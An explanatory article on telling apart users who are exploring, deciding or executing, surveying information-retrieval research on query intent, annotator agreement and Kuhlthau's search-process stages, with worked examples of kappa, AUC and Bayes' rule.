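# Inferring whether a user is exploring or deciding: lessons from information retrieval

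## What exploring and deciding mean, and why search researchers studied them

Information retrieval is the study of how people look for information and how computer systems find it for them. Most work in the field is about matching a query, meaning the words a person types, to documents in a collection. A smaller line of work, now more than forty years old, studies what the person wants the information for and how far they have got with the task that prompted the search. Conversational assistants also face the problem of inferring purpose and progress, because people who differ in both can send them identical words.

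Three people might ask "which laptop should I get?" and need different replies. The first has never bought a laptop and doesn't know what kinds exist or why some cost four times as much as others. It helps to describe the main kinds and the few features that drive the price, and perhaps to ask what the laptop is for. Recommending a single model would be premature, because this person can't yet judge it. The second has spent a week reading reviews and has narrowed the choice to three models. This person needs a recommendation and a comparison of how the three differ, and would find an overview of the market tedious. The third chose a model last month and is now on a shop's website, looking at four listings with nearly the same name. This person only needs to know which listing is the right one.

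The first person is exploring, which means learning what options or criteria exist before being ready to choose. The second is deciding, which means comparing known options in order to commit to one. The third is executing, which means they have already chosen and only want to find that option or act on their choice. Research on product search calls this target finding. Someone who compares two laptops simply to learn what a graphics card does is still exploring, because they aren't trying to commit to either one.

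These states are separate from topic, urgency and expertise, which are easy to mistake for them. Topic doesn't distinguish the three people, since all of them are asking about laptops. Urgency doesn't identify the state either, although a hurried buyer sounds like a decided one. A student whose laptop died this morning may need a new one by tonight and have no idea what is on sale, while someone who has chosen a model may wait two months for a discount. Expertise is also an unreliable guide. A novice acting on a friend's advice can be executing, and an engineer who has bought laptops for twenty years can be exploring a new type of processor.

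Ambiguous wording is also a separate problem. A query such as "jaguar" can mean the car or the animal, and one question settles which. "Which laptop should I get?" has a clear meaning, but the person asking could still be either exploring or deciding.

### Why a query leaves the need open

The classic account of this gap is *ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982), which built on Nicholas Belkin's 1980 idea of an "anomalous state of knowledge". A person turns to a search system after noticing that what they know is not enough to solve a problem. That inadequacy is the anomaly. To use the system, they have to specify what they need, which they generally can't do because they would have to describe knowledge they lack.

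Belkin and colleagues were arguing against the "best-match" principle, on which search systems of the time relied. Under this principle, the ideal response to a request is the text that most resembles it. They found that it assumes people can state precisely what they require, and that a request and a document are the same kind of thing, so that resemblance between them is a sign of usefulness. They pointed out that a document sets out what its author knows, whereas a request comes from what the searcher doesn't know. For example, the text that most resembles "which laptop should I get?" is probably a forum post by another buyer who doesn't know which one to get.

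They also tried to find out how common the difficulty was. They interviewed people about the problems behind their searches and turned each person's description into a network of words that occurred near one another. Only two of the 35 people had a state of knowledge for which best match seemed suitable. They judged this from the shape of the networks and did not test search results, and 35 people who brought problems to an information system around 1980 are a poor guide to how many laptop buyers can say what they want. They allowed that some people can specify their need exactly. Someone who is executing, for example, knows the name of the thing they want, and a system that matches the name will serve them well. Their account of the difficulty fits exploring best. Someone who is deciding falls in between, because they can name the options but often not the criterion for choosing among them.

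If people can't describe the information they need, a system has to find it out another way. Belkin and colleagues proposed asking people about their problem instead of the information they wanted, and expected the need to change with each exchange. They also drew on Oddy's earlier program THOMAS, which worked without a formulated query. It showed users documents and used their reactions to update its model of the relevant subject area. Asking people and watching how they react are still the main methods.

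### Two ways of sorting searches

Web search engines gave researchers a more practical reason to study searchers' purposes, because different purposes call for different results. In 2002, *A taxonomy of web search* by Broder divided queries into three classes. In a navigational query, the searcher wants to reach a particular site, so there is usually one right answer. In an informational query, the searcher wants information that they assume is on one or more pages. In a transactional query, the searcher wants to reach a site to do something further there, such as shop or download a file. A Stanford NLP textbook covers the same three classes and adds that the class also matters for advertising, since a query may reveal an intention to buy.

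Broder measured how common the classes were at AltaVista, then a well-known search engine. A pop-up survey between June and November 2001 drew 3,190 valid responses, from about one in ten of the users who saw it. Broder also took 1,000 random queries from a day's log, removed those that were sexual or not in English, and inspected the first 400 remaining. Navigational queries accounted for 24.5% in the survey and 20% in the log analysis. The figures were about 36% and 30% for transactional queries, and about 39% and 48% for informational ones.

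These numbers are less reliable than they look. The survey respondents were self-selected, and under 1% of their queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log. No simple survey question would separate informational from transactional queries, so the survey's figures for those two classes are based on a closer reading of 200 queries alongside the searchers' explanations. The log had no such explanations, and Broder called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

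The informational class is also a catch-all for queries that were neither navigational nor transactional, so it contains most exploring and most deciding. Yet the classes can separate shoppers who are equally close to a decision. In the survey, 8.16% of respondents said they were shopping for something to buy on the internet and 5.46% for something to buy elsewhere. Broder thought a query from the second group was probably informational. Two people equally set on the same laptop would therefore belong to different classes if one planned to pay online and the other in a store, and the survey had no question about how close either was to choosing.

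Marchionini (2006), in *Exploratory Search*, instead divided searches by the kind of mental work they involve. Lookup covers searches with a definite answer, such as finding a fact, reaching a known item or checking a claim, as well as navigation and transactions. Exploratory search covers the broader activities of learning and investigating, in which people go through several rounds of queries and spend much of their time reading and judging the results. The kinds overlap, since people often do a quick lookup while learning something.

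Exploratory search includes a good deal of deciding as well as exploring. Marchionini lists comparison under learning, and evaluation and planning under investigating. Investigating also requires substantial prior knowledge, so it is an activity for experts as much as beginners. Athukorala et al. (2016) drew the same line in a controlled study meant to separate exploratory search from lookup by easily measured behaviour. They used comparison, knowledge acquisition and planning as exploratory tasks, and fact-finding, navigation and question answering as lookup tasks. A program that learned this distinction perfectly could still classify the first and second laptop buyers the same way.

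Some invented laptop searches, sorted all three ways, show how the schemes cross:

| State | Search | Class in Broder | Activity in Marchionini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | "types of laptop" | Informational | Learning |
| Exploring | the name of an electronics shop, to browse its site | Navigational | Lookup |
| Deciding | "model A vs model B" | Informational | Learning |
| Deciding | "model A battery life" | Informational | Lookup |
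| Executing | "buy model A online" | Transactional | Lookup |
| Executing | "shops near me with model A" | Probably informational | Lookup |

The categories in these schemes don't line up because the schemes describe different things. Broder classified query intent, the purpose behind a single query. Exploring, deciding and executing are task stages, which describe how far a person has got in the larger task, and one stage can lead to many kinds of query. Carol Kuhlthau's model of the search process, from library research, describes stages in this sense. In *Taking Search to Task*, Shah, White and colleagues (2023) represent the relation between tasks and queries as a tree. "Arrange a vacation in Austin" divides into finding dates and making bookings, bookings divide into flights and a hotel, and at the bottom are single actions such as queries and clicks. Inferring a stage means working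 up from the actions towards the task. In their view, the field has mostly stayed near the bottom, treating a task as a collection of queries, and software supports booking a flight much better than planning the holiday.

### What a search log holds

Most of the evidence about stages comes from search logs, which are lists of timestamped events. Suppose someone sends the query "good laptop for college" at 19:02:10 and the engine returns a page of ten results. They click the third result at 19:02:31, then send "model A vs model B" at 19:06:05. Researchers would call the second query a reformulation, which is a query that changes the previous one in the same session. A session is one person's run of queries and clicks, and by the usual convention it ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The gap between the click and the next query, three minutes and 34 seconds, serves as an estimate of dwell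 time, which is how long the person kept the page open.

The log doesn't record whether a user read the page or did something else, or what happened away from the search system. Shah and colleagues count reading a book and talking to friends among the actions that make up a task, and a search system may record neither. For example, a buyer may have explored the options over dinner with a knowledgeable friend, so their first query in the log already names one model.

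Asking people directly is difficult too. Marchionini noted that searchers often won't take the extra step of telling a system which results were relevant, even though this feedback improves retrieval. Much of the appeal of logs is that they record behaviour without any extra effort from searchers.

### Four measures

Standard measures in studies of search include precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant items that the system retrieved. Both work equally well for labels such as "exploring" and "deciding". Suppose that 20 out of 100 requests come from people who are deciding, and a program flags 10 requests as deciding, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.8. Its recall is 8/20, or 0.4, because it missed 12 of the 20.

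When the items are documents, "relevant" has to mean relevant to the user's need. A lecture from the University of Cambridge gives the example of a query about wine and heart attacks. A report of a speech that had "at the heart" of it "an attack on the wine industry" matches the words very well but is useless to the person asking. The balance between precision and recall also depends on what the person is doing. Someone who wants one particular site only needs the first result to be right. Marchionini observed that recall tends to matter more in investigative searches, since a missed item may be the important one, and that the web engines of 2006 had tuned their first page of results for precision.

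Many programs give each request a score instead of a yes or no. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores rank the requests. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose two people who are deciding get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who are exploring get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each decider with each explorer gives six pairs, and the decider scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

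All three measures presuppose correct labels to count against, and usually somebody has to supply those by hand. This is harder than it sounds. Shah and colleagues tried marking real search sessions by stage (beginning, continuing, ending) and by the support the searcher could use, and found their scheme less robust than they had hoped. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula, which *Rating experiments in forestry* applies to people marking trees, is

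κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the observed share of agreeing pairs of ratings and pₑ is the share to expect by chance. With two labels, pₑ = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the proportion of all ratings that carry the first label.

Suppose three raters label four requests as exploring or deciding. All three choose exploring for the first request, two do for the second, one does for the third, and none do for the fourth. All pairs of raters agree on the first and fourth requests, but only one pair in three agrees on the second and third, so the observed agreement p₀ is the average of 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which is 2/3. Half of the twelve ratings are "exploring", so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 1/2. Kappa is then (2/3 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/3, where 1 would be complete agreement and 0 would be no better than chance.

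Kappa can also be very low when raters seem to agree on nearly everything. If three raters label ten requests and all choose the same label except for one "deciding" rating, 93% of the pairs of ratings on the same request agree. Because one label is so common, chance alone would produce slightly more agreement than that, so kappa is about −0.03.

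## Defining labels that people can agree on

Before a program can learn to tell exploring from deciding, someone has to label examples of each. The labels can come from outsiders who read the query, from records of what searchers clicked on, or from the searchers themselves. Labels from these sources often conflict, even for simpler distinctions.

### Early classifiers and the labels behind them

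Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008), in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, automated the sorting of queries into Broder's three classes. They wrote rules for each class and ran them on over 1.5 million queries from several hundred thousand search engine users. The program labelled more than 80% of the queries informational, and about 10% each navigational and transactional. The researchers also labelled 400 queries by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs for 74%. They described the intent behind the other 26% as vague or multi-faceted, and suggested using probabilities instead of single labels.

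An accuracy of 74% is less impressive than it sounds, because one class is so common. If about 80% of the 400 queries were informational, as the program's output suggests, labeling every query informational would have been about 80% accurate. The estimate that 80% were informational is uncertain, though, because it comes from a program that disagreed with people about a quarter of the time.

In *Survey and evaluation of query intent detection methods*, Brenes, Gayo-Avello and Pérez-González (2009) rebuilt an earlier program's rules for navigational queries, which look for signs such as a web address ending or the name of a company or person. They tested the rules on 6,624 queries sent from the United States to Microsoft's MSN search engine in May 2006. The combined rules had a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 0.53. But 27% of the sample was navigational, so a query that the rules flagged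 was no more likely to be navigational than one picked at random. The rule for address endings had a precision of 0.997 but found under a fifth of the navigational queries. The name rules did much worse. Brenes and colleagues had to compile their own lists of names, and thought that removing ambiguous entries would greatly improve the results, so this wasn't quite a test of the original program.

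Their human labellers also varied widely. Two people labelled each query, and a third settled any disagreement. Measured against the final labels, the labellers' recall ranged from 0.34 to 0.92.

In *Detecting Online Commercial Intention (OCI)*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2006) built a detector for whether a query's purpose was commercial, such as buying, selling or paying for a service. They also divided commercial activity into two phases. In the Research phase, people look up general information, read reviews and compare prices. In the Commit phase, they have made up their minds. Research combines exploring and deciding, while Commit corresponds to executing. They left detecting the phase for future work.

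Three labellers judged 1,408 random queries from one day of MSN's US log. They could answer "commercial", "non-commercial" or, if unsure, "confused", and a label counted if at least two of them agreed on it. This produced 602 commercial queries and 790 non-commercial ones, leaving only 16 others. So few were left partly because the labellers judged what people in general would want from a query, not what the sender wanted. Under this rule, everyone who sends the same query gets the same label, so "digital camera" is commercial even when the sender is a student writing about the history of photography.

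The best detector learned from the words on the first page of search results, and reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.82. A cruder one averaged scores from the pages that the results linked to. It labelled every query commercial, so its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.43, the share of commercial queries in the data.

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to follow people's whole sessions and see which ones ended in a purchase. They decided against it because many people buy by phone or in a shop, and because tracking people after they leave the search engine would invade their privacy.

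### Crowdworkers, clicks and searchers on the same queries

Both projects treated human labels as correct. Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) tested that assumption in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* by comparing three ways of labelling 49,919 queries that people sent to T-Online, a large German search portal, in 2007.

Paid crowdworkers answered four yes/no questions about each query: whether the user wanted one particular website, wanted to do something online such as buy or download (transactional intent), was likely to spend money (commercial intent), or wanted something local. A query with no "yes" counted as informational. Two workers judged each query, and they often disagreed. Both called 11% of the queries transactional, but at least one did so for 39%. For commercial intent, the figures were 19% and 46%.

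Second, they looked at the 24,807 queries that had received at least 100 clicks. Of the queries where at least 90% of clicks went to the first result, 81% had been labeled navigational by both crowdworkers and only 5% by neither. Clicks on advertisements were a weaker sign of commercial intent. Even where advertisements drew at least 60% of clicks, both workers had labeled only 52% of the queries commercial. These figures also pool clicks from everyone who sent the same query, so they can't distinguish between people who sent it for different reasons.

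Third, they put a link to a survey on the results page whenever someone sent one of the sampled queries, and 549 people answered questions about the search they had just made. The searcher and the crowdworkers chose exactly the same labels for only 11% of these queries. According to the searchers' answers, 35% of the queries were navigational, whereas both crowdworkers had called 68% of the same queries navigational.

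The crowdworkers did badly for fairly clear reasons. They saw only a few words, without the surrounding session or clicks, had no training beyond written instructions and couldn't ask questions. Some of the instructions also settled hard cases by convention. A product name alone, such as "Audi A5", didn't count as transactional even if the searcher wanted to order the car.

Many of the searchers' answers about their own purposes didn't fit their queries. Some people typed a web address and then reported that they had no specific site in mind. Others described their searches in general instead of the one they had just made. Even when Lewandowski and colleagues ignored the free-text answers, only 260 of the 549 responses passed their plausibility checks. They suspected that people hadn't read the questions properly or had found them confusing. They also suggested that some people may not consistently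 know what they are looking for and may want the search engine to give them ideas. If so, people who are exploring may be the least able to report a purpose.

A weakness of their checks is that they rejected answers that didn't match the apparent meaning of the query, which assumes that an outsider can tell the purpose from the words. People who sent identical queries also tended to give different answers, but this may not be a mistake, since they may have wanted different things.

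Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*, used a smaller and more careful design. Eleven academic colleagues installed a browser plugin that logged their Google queries, and labelled 605 of them, generally within two days of the search. Four of the researchers then labelled the queries as outsiders. This gave two sets of kappas, one for agreement among outsiders and one for agreement between outsiders and searchers:

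| What they labelled | Outsider with outsider | Outsider with searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| How much the date matters | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Broder's class | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Specific or explorative goal | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The last row comes closest to separating executing from exploring, and the outsiders barely beat chance on it. In the row on dates, the outsiders agreed with one another moderately well, but their labels had little to do with what the searchers reported. Studies that only measure agreement among outsiders can't detect this problem.

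Russell, Tang and colleagues at Google had reached a similar conclusion in *Task Behaviors During Web Search* (2009). They labelled 700 sessions by hand, then had 23 searchers label 252 days of their own sessions. They concluded that searchers label their own sessions most accurately, and that an outsider or a program has great difficulty working out the person's goal.

This seems to conflict with the T-Online survey, but Russell's and Verberne's participants had agreed to label many of their own searches, whereas T-Online's had clicked a link in the middle of a search. Searchers' own labels are probably the best available when people understand the question and have time to answer it. The evidence comes from only 34 people, 11 of them academics, so this may not hold for the public.

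Unreliable labels also make it hard to know how good a classifier is. Lewandowski and colleagues asked how far to trust a program that matches 80% of human judgments if the judgments are sometimes wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, and people choose the right one 80% of the time. A program that matches 80% of their labels could be right every time, if it disagrees with people only where they are wrong, or just 60% of the time, if it repeats all their mistakes and adds its own.

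### Two people search for "iPhone"

The three-way division into exploring, deciding and executing has its closest precedent in product search. *User Intent, Behaviour, and Perceived Satisfaction in Product Search* (Su, He and colleagues, 2018) opens with two people who sent the query "iPhone" to a shopping site. The first wanted a white iPhone 5, clicked the second result, looked at it for 35 seconds and was satisfied. The second wanted to find out which iPhone was the best value, clicked all three of the top results, spent about 40 seconds on each and was not satisfied. Both saw the same results and neither bought anything, so only their clicks gave any hint that one search had succeeded and the other had failed.

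To find out what kinds of product search exist, Su and colleagues ran a survey through the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Respondents described their latest product search, listed their queries and named anything they had bought. Of 355 replies, 295 were clear enough to use. About three quarters of the respondents were between 18 and 30. Three search professionals coded each reply by whether the person needed to buy soon, how specific the target was and how the person searched. They arrived at three categories:

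- **Target finding:** the person has a specific product in mind, often down to the brand. One respondent's phone had broken, and they searched for "iPhone 7".
- **Decision making:** the person needs to buy something and knows the type of product, but compares brands or models before choosing. One wanted a refrigerator for a dormitory, compared brands and chose a Haier.
- **Exploration:** the person has no specific target and mostly browses. This can be casual, like the respondent who was bored in class and searched for "dress" and "shoes", or purposeful, like looking for a birthday present.

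These categories only roughly match executing, deciding and exploring. Su and colleagues would put someone who has never bought a laptop but needs one this week under decision making, because that person knows the type of product and intends to buy. Yet the same person can't name a single model and is still exploring. Su and colleagues' exploration category also includes people who are killing time. *AgenticShop* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, makes a similar distinction. It uses the query "Searching for earbud headphones" as an example of selecting among alternatives, but also describes the query as a way a user might start exploring.

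The researchers then tested whether other people could apply the categories. Three new annotators labelled the 295 survey replies and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.756. At least two of them agreed on a category for 288 of the replies.

To test on real searches, Su and colleagues sampled 1,000 users of a large commercial shopping site and took every query they had sent from mobile devices on one day in October 2016. They split the queries at gaps of 30 minutes, which gave 1,800 sessions. Eighteen annotators worked in groups of three, and each group labelled 300 sessions. The annotators saw the queries and the titles of any products the user had clicked on, put in the cart or bought. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.492 to 0.639 across the groups, with a mean of 0.545.

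Given how common each category was, these kappas imply that two annotators agreed on about 87% of the survey replies but only 75% of the logged sessions. The obvious difference is that the survey replies included people's own explanations. An annotator can choose a category from "I just felt bored at class" but not from the queries "dress" and "shoes" alone. Requests to an assistant fall somewhere in between, since people often explain a little of what they want.

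The survey and the logs had almost the same mix of categories. Decision making made up 61.8% of the survey and 60.1% of the logs. This supports the overall proportions, but it doesn't show that the individual labels were right, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

### How the three groups behaved

Su and colleagues compared behaviour in the labelled sessions:

| | Target finding | Decision making | Exploration |
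|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 15.7% | 60.1% | 24.2% |
| Sessions with more than one query | 40.89% | 45.19% | 81.93% |
| Queries per session | 2.05 | 2.20 | 4.20 |
| Result pages viewed per query | 2.91 | 5.11 | 4.82 |
| Clicks per session | 3.47 | 5.51 | 8.27 |
| Clicks per query | 1.67 | 2.51 | 1.97 |
| Length of first query, in Chinese characters | 7.35 | 5.76 | 5.58 |
| Similarity of first and last query, from 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
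| Added a product to the cart | 7.06% | 12.83% | 14.22% |
| Bought a product | 10.04% | 10.98% | 8.67% |

Target finders sent longer, more specific queries and looked at fewer results. The other two groups looked equally deep into the results but differed in their queries. Decision makers stayed with one kind of product and clicked on more results for each query. Explorers moved from one kind of product to another, so their last query had almost nothing in common with their first.

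The last two rows show that people bought something in about one session in ten whatever their intent, so a purchase is very weak evidence of which group they were in. Exploring sessions had the highest rate of adding to the cart, even though a full cart might suggest that someone is close to choosing. Some people evidently use the cart to keep track of things they like. In target finding, more sessions ended in a purchase than included adding to the cart, and Su and colleagues suggested that these people tend to buy directly once they find the right product.

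The researchers also ran a laboratory study with 20 people from their university, half of them women. Each participant used a mobile phone to complete six target-finding tasks, such as buying a JanSport backpack, and six decision-making tasks, such as finding a good router. Participants then had at least ten minutes to search for whatever they liked, which served as exploration. They rated their satisfaction with each query's results from 1 to 5, giving 659 rated queries.

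Satisfaction averaged 4.27 when people chose something they would buy and 3.01 when they didn't. But 38% of the queries without a purchase still scored 4 or 5, so a shop that counted every search without a sale as a failure would misjudge many of them. Satisfaction also rose with the number of clicks, most strongly in decision making, where people need to open several products to compare them.

The researchers then trained a program to predict satisfaction from clicks, time spent and how far people scrolled. Its AUC was 0.760 for decision making, 0.651 for target finding and 0.610 for exploration. The program was given the type of task each person was doing, so these scores don't show that it could have inferred intent. They do suggest that success is harder to recognise when a person is exploring. Su and colleagues thought this was because explorers have no target, so their satisfaction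 may depend on things such as whether the results pleasantly surprise them.

### How much a second query reveals

The number of queries looks like a useful signal, since over 80% of exploring sessions have a second query, compared with under half of the others. But these figures alone don't show that someone who sends a second query is probably exploring.

Bayes' rule shows how far this conclusion holds. It combines how common each category is to begin with, called the base rate, with how often each category produces the signal:

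P(exploration | second query) = P(second query | exploration) × P(exploration) / P(second query)

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 sessions in the proportions that Su and colleagues found:

| | Sessions | With a second query | Share of sessions with a second query | Share of one-query sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target finding | 157 | 64 | 12% | 20% |
| Decision making | 601 | 272 | 51% | 71% |
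| Exploration | 242 | 198 | 37% | 9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 534 | 100% | 100% |

A second query raises the probability of exploration from 24% to 37%, but decision making is still more likely, at 51%. Decision makers send a second query less often, but there are enough of them to account for most second queries.

Someone who is exploring is 1.8 times as likely to send a second query as someone who is decision making (81.93 / 45.19). But decision making is 2.5 times as common overall (60.1 / 24.2), so a signal would have to favour exploration by more than 2.5 to 1 to make exploration the better guess. A program that had to name one category would therefore choose decision making whether or not there was a second query, and it would be right for 601 sessions in 1,000, the same as if it had ignored the signal. The signal only helps a system that can use the probabilities, for example by treating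 a 37% chance of exploration differently from a 9% chance.

The result depends heavily on the base rates. If the three categories were equally common, a second query would make exploration the most likely, at 49%. Su and colleagues' base rates come from people using one shopping site on their phones on a single day in 2016. People who ask a general assistant about laptops may well be at an earlier stage than people already on a shopping site. If so, these figures would understate the probability of exploring. The decision-making category also includes people who can't yet name any options, so 51% isn't the probability that someone is comparing known models.

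### When the labels are made from the signals

The link these figures show between labels and signals is also partly circular. Su and colleagues asked whether people with different intents behave differently, but their annotators had inferred the intents from behaviour. The definition of target finding mentions specific keywords, so it is no surprise that target-finding sessions had longer queries. The definition of exploration includes having several kinds of product in view, which nearly guarantees that the first and last queries will differ.

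This problem could affect the query count too. Suppose a bored shopper searches for "coat", looks around and leaves. With only one query to judge by, an annotator might well label the session as decision making. If the shopper had gone on to search for "shoes", the annotator would have chosen exploration. If 60 of the 1,000 sessions above were mislabeled this way, the true share of exploring sessions with a second query would be 66% instead of 82%. Exploration would account for 22% of the one-query sessions instead of 9%. The 37% figure would stay the same, because only one-query sessions were mislabeled.

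Some of the differences are harder to explain this way. In target finding, 39% of queries led to clicks only among the top five results, compared with about 22% in the other groups. No definition mentions the position of a result, and the annotators worked from product titles.

The laboratory study offers a partial check because the researchers assigned the intents in advance. People looked further down the results in target finding than in decision making, the reverse of the pattern in the logs. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Su and colleagues suggested that participants didn't know the assigned products well and wanted to be sure they had found the right ones. With 20 participants and assigned tasks, we can't tell from this study whether the pattern in the logs is real, but it does show that a better test needs labels that come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

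Recent work on conversational systems involves the same trade-off. *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 among seven annotators who sorted 500 dialogues into six intents. The annotators reached this agreement by following guidelines based on observable signals, such as how much history a user had or whether a list of candidates was present. Such labels suit a program that has to route requests consistently, but the agreement can't show that the signals indicate what users want, since the guidelines define the intents by those signals.

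Agreement drops when annotators have to judge the state of a person's task. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers read 300 chatbot conversations and judged whether the user's task in each was completed, partially completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of only 0.25. A language model labelled the same conversations, but its labels mostly reflected whether the user had a concrete task to complete, rather than whether the user had finished it.

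More context helps assessors agree on labels. In *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026), the researchers couldn't interpret information requests without knowing the task behind them, so they gave an outside assessor this information too. The assessor sorted 147 requests into 20 categories and reached a kappa of 0.84 with the researchers' own labels. Agreement was higher than in the study that used three levels of completion without this context, although the two studies labelled very different things.

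### A labelling procedure

The definitions should be based on facts about the person and leave out the behaviour that a study wants to test. Two questions are enough to assign a label. The first is whether the person has already chosen. If they have, they are executing. If they haven't, the second question is whether they can name the options they are choosing among and want to commit to one. If both are true, they are deciding, and otherwise they are exploring. Under these definitions, the first-time buyer who needs a laptop this week is exploring, despite intending to buy. An annotator who can't answer one of the questions should choose "cannot tell".

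1. **Fix the moment.** The label applies to one request, and annotators see that request and everything before it. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how language models handle information-seeking, uses this rule and forbids annotators from considering later turns. Su and colleagues' annotators saw whole sessions, including purchases, which an assistant replying to the second message can't do.

2. **Ask the person where possible.** The questions should be concrete and concern this request alone: "Had you already picked one?" and "Which ones were you choosing between?" These are easier to answer than a question about categories of search. Lewandowski and colleagues also recommended including "traps", which catch people who answer without reading.

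3. **Have at least three outsiders label the same requests independently.** A retail project, *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), collected labels for 12,980 records but had only one person label each, so it couldn't measure agreement at all. If a model also labels the requests, annotators shouldn't see its answers until they have finished, a precaution that *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) took to keep the model from influencing them.

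4. **Keep "cannot tell" separate from "none of these".** Su and colleagues had one label, "others", for both. The first means that the evidence is insufficient, and the second means that the categories don't fit, for instance because the person only wants to chat. Annotators should write a short reason for either.

5. **Keep the difficult requests.** It is common to drop them before testing a classifier. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, removed ambiguous conversations from its validation sample. Only a handful were involved there, but if a fifth of requests are ambiguous, a test without them will overstate how well the program does in use. For *Why They Link* (2026), a study of why people put links in social media posts, researchers instead ran a second round of labelling on the posts with low agreement. The first-round labels should stay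 on file.

6. **Store every label with its source.** A single "correct" label hides who chose it and what they knew. Agreement among outsiders and agreement between outsiders and the person asking should be separate figures, along with how often each group chose "cannot tell".

An invented record for "which laptop should I get?", sent as the first message of a conversation, might look like this:

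| Who labelled it | What they had to go on | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person asking | Their own situation, one minute later | Deciding | "I was stuck between two models" |
| Annotator 1 | The message | Exploring | Names no model |
| Annotator 2 | The message | Cannot tell | Could have a shortlist |
| Annotator 3 | The message | Exploring | Sounds like a beginner |
| Language model | The message | Exploring | Broad question |

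A majority vote would label this request as exploring and count the language model's answer as correct. If the label from each source is kept separate, the record shows that the person was deciding and that only Annotator 2 recognised how little the message revealed.

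## How information needs change as a task proceeds

A person may move from exploring to deciding within a week. Carol Kuhlthau, a library researcher at Rutgers University, developed the best-known account of how this happens. She first studied secondary school students in the 1980s, then tested her model on larger groups of library users and on people at work.

### Kuhlthau's six stages

Kuhlthau, in *Information Search Process*, divides a search into six stages, each with its own thoughts, feelings and actions:

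| Stage | Thoughts | Feelings | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | What does the task involve, and what do I already know? | Uncertainty, apprehension | Discussing possible topics and approaches |
| Selection | Which topic suits the task, my time, my interests and the available information? | Brief optimism after choosing, or anxiety if the choice drags on | Asking others, skimming for an overview |
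| Exploration | How do I get my bearings? | Confusion, frustration, doubt | Reading general information and relating it to what they know |
| Formulation | Which idea could guide the rest of the work? | Growing clarity and confidence | Reflecting on the reading, narrowing the topic |
| Collection | What supports or extends my idea? | Confidence, deeper interest | Selecting material on that idea, taking detailed notes |
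| Presentation | What does it all add up to? | Relief, then satisfaction or disappointment | A last search, which mostly turns up familiar material, and preparing to use the findings |

The label "exploring" covers more than Kuhlthau's third stage, exploration. It also includes people who have just noticed a gap in their knowledge or are skimming to see which topics are possible.

Kuhlthau's model applies to complex tasks that have a definite beginning and end and require a good deal of learning. When she studied people at work, she found that those with a simple question to answer, or a source to check for changes, usually didn't go through stages. Many requests to an assistant are of this kind. When someone asks how many grams are in an ounce, for example, an annotator should be able to label the request's stage "none of these".

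### Why reading more can make people less certain

Kuhlthau found that people's confidence often falls sharply soon after they start reading. Her "principle of uncertainty" holds that information commonly increases uncertainty in the early stages of a search.

Her explanation draws on the psychologist George Kelly, who thought that people make sense of new information by fitting it to ideas they already hold. Early in a search, much of what they read doesn't fit, and the sources often contradict one another. For example, someone who assumes that expensive laptops are faster may be more confused after reading one test in which a cheap laptop wins and another with the opposite result.

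Information that repeats what people know is easy to judge, but too much of it bores them. New information is harder to judge because people may have to change their ideas before they can see its use, and too much of it makes them anxious. Beginners get the most new information and have the least knowledge to compare it with.

At this stage people also find it hard to say exactly what they need, as Belkin and colleagues had argued. Some give up, and Kuhlthau notes that nobody knows how many. People who gave up can look the same in a search log as people who found the answer, because both stopped searching.

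She also observes that people who have finished a search may deny that they were ever confused. This is a good reason to ask people about their stage soon after a request. For example, a buyer who is happy with their new laptop may sincerely say they always knew what they wanted.

Kuhlthau considers the confusion a normal part of learning, so she doesn't think a system should try to remove it as fast as possible. She recommends helping people with what they can't do alone, or can do only with difficulty. Help at other times can feel intrusive or overwhelming. She also warns that systems make the early stages worse by presenting "everything" at once.

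### What changes when people find a focus

The turning point is the fourth stage, when people form a focus, the guiding idea that turns a general topic into a definite need. Kuhlthau compares the focus to a hypothesis. It occasionally comes suddenly but more often emerges gradually. People choose it by the same four criteria they used to choose the topic: the task, the time they have, their interests and the information available.

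A focus makes the rest of the search easier because it gives people a way to judge what they find. A student whose topic is "social media" can't rule out much, since nearly anything on the subject might matter. Once the student settles on whether social media affects how teenagers sleep, they can easily dismiss most articles and recognize the few useful ones. The student can also tell a librarian or a search engine what to look for. General introductions to the topic, which helped a week earlier, are no longer useful.

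People often try to go straight from choosing a topic to collecting material on it, without first finding a focus. Someone who is busily saving articles may therefore not have a focus yet.

Finding a focus is related to moving from exploring to deciding, but they aren't the same. A laptop buyer who wants something light enough to carry every day, but doesn't know a single model that qualifies, has a focus and is still exploring. Another buyer may intend to buy one of three models from a friend's list but have no idea how to choose, and so be deciding without a focus. Kuhlthau's students had to choose a topic and then an angle on it, so they could go from exploring to deciding twice within one essay.

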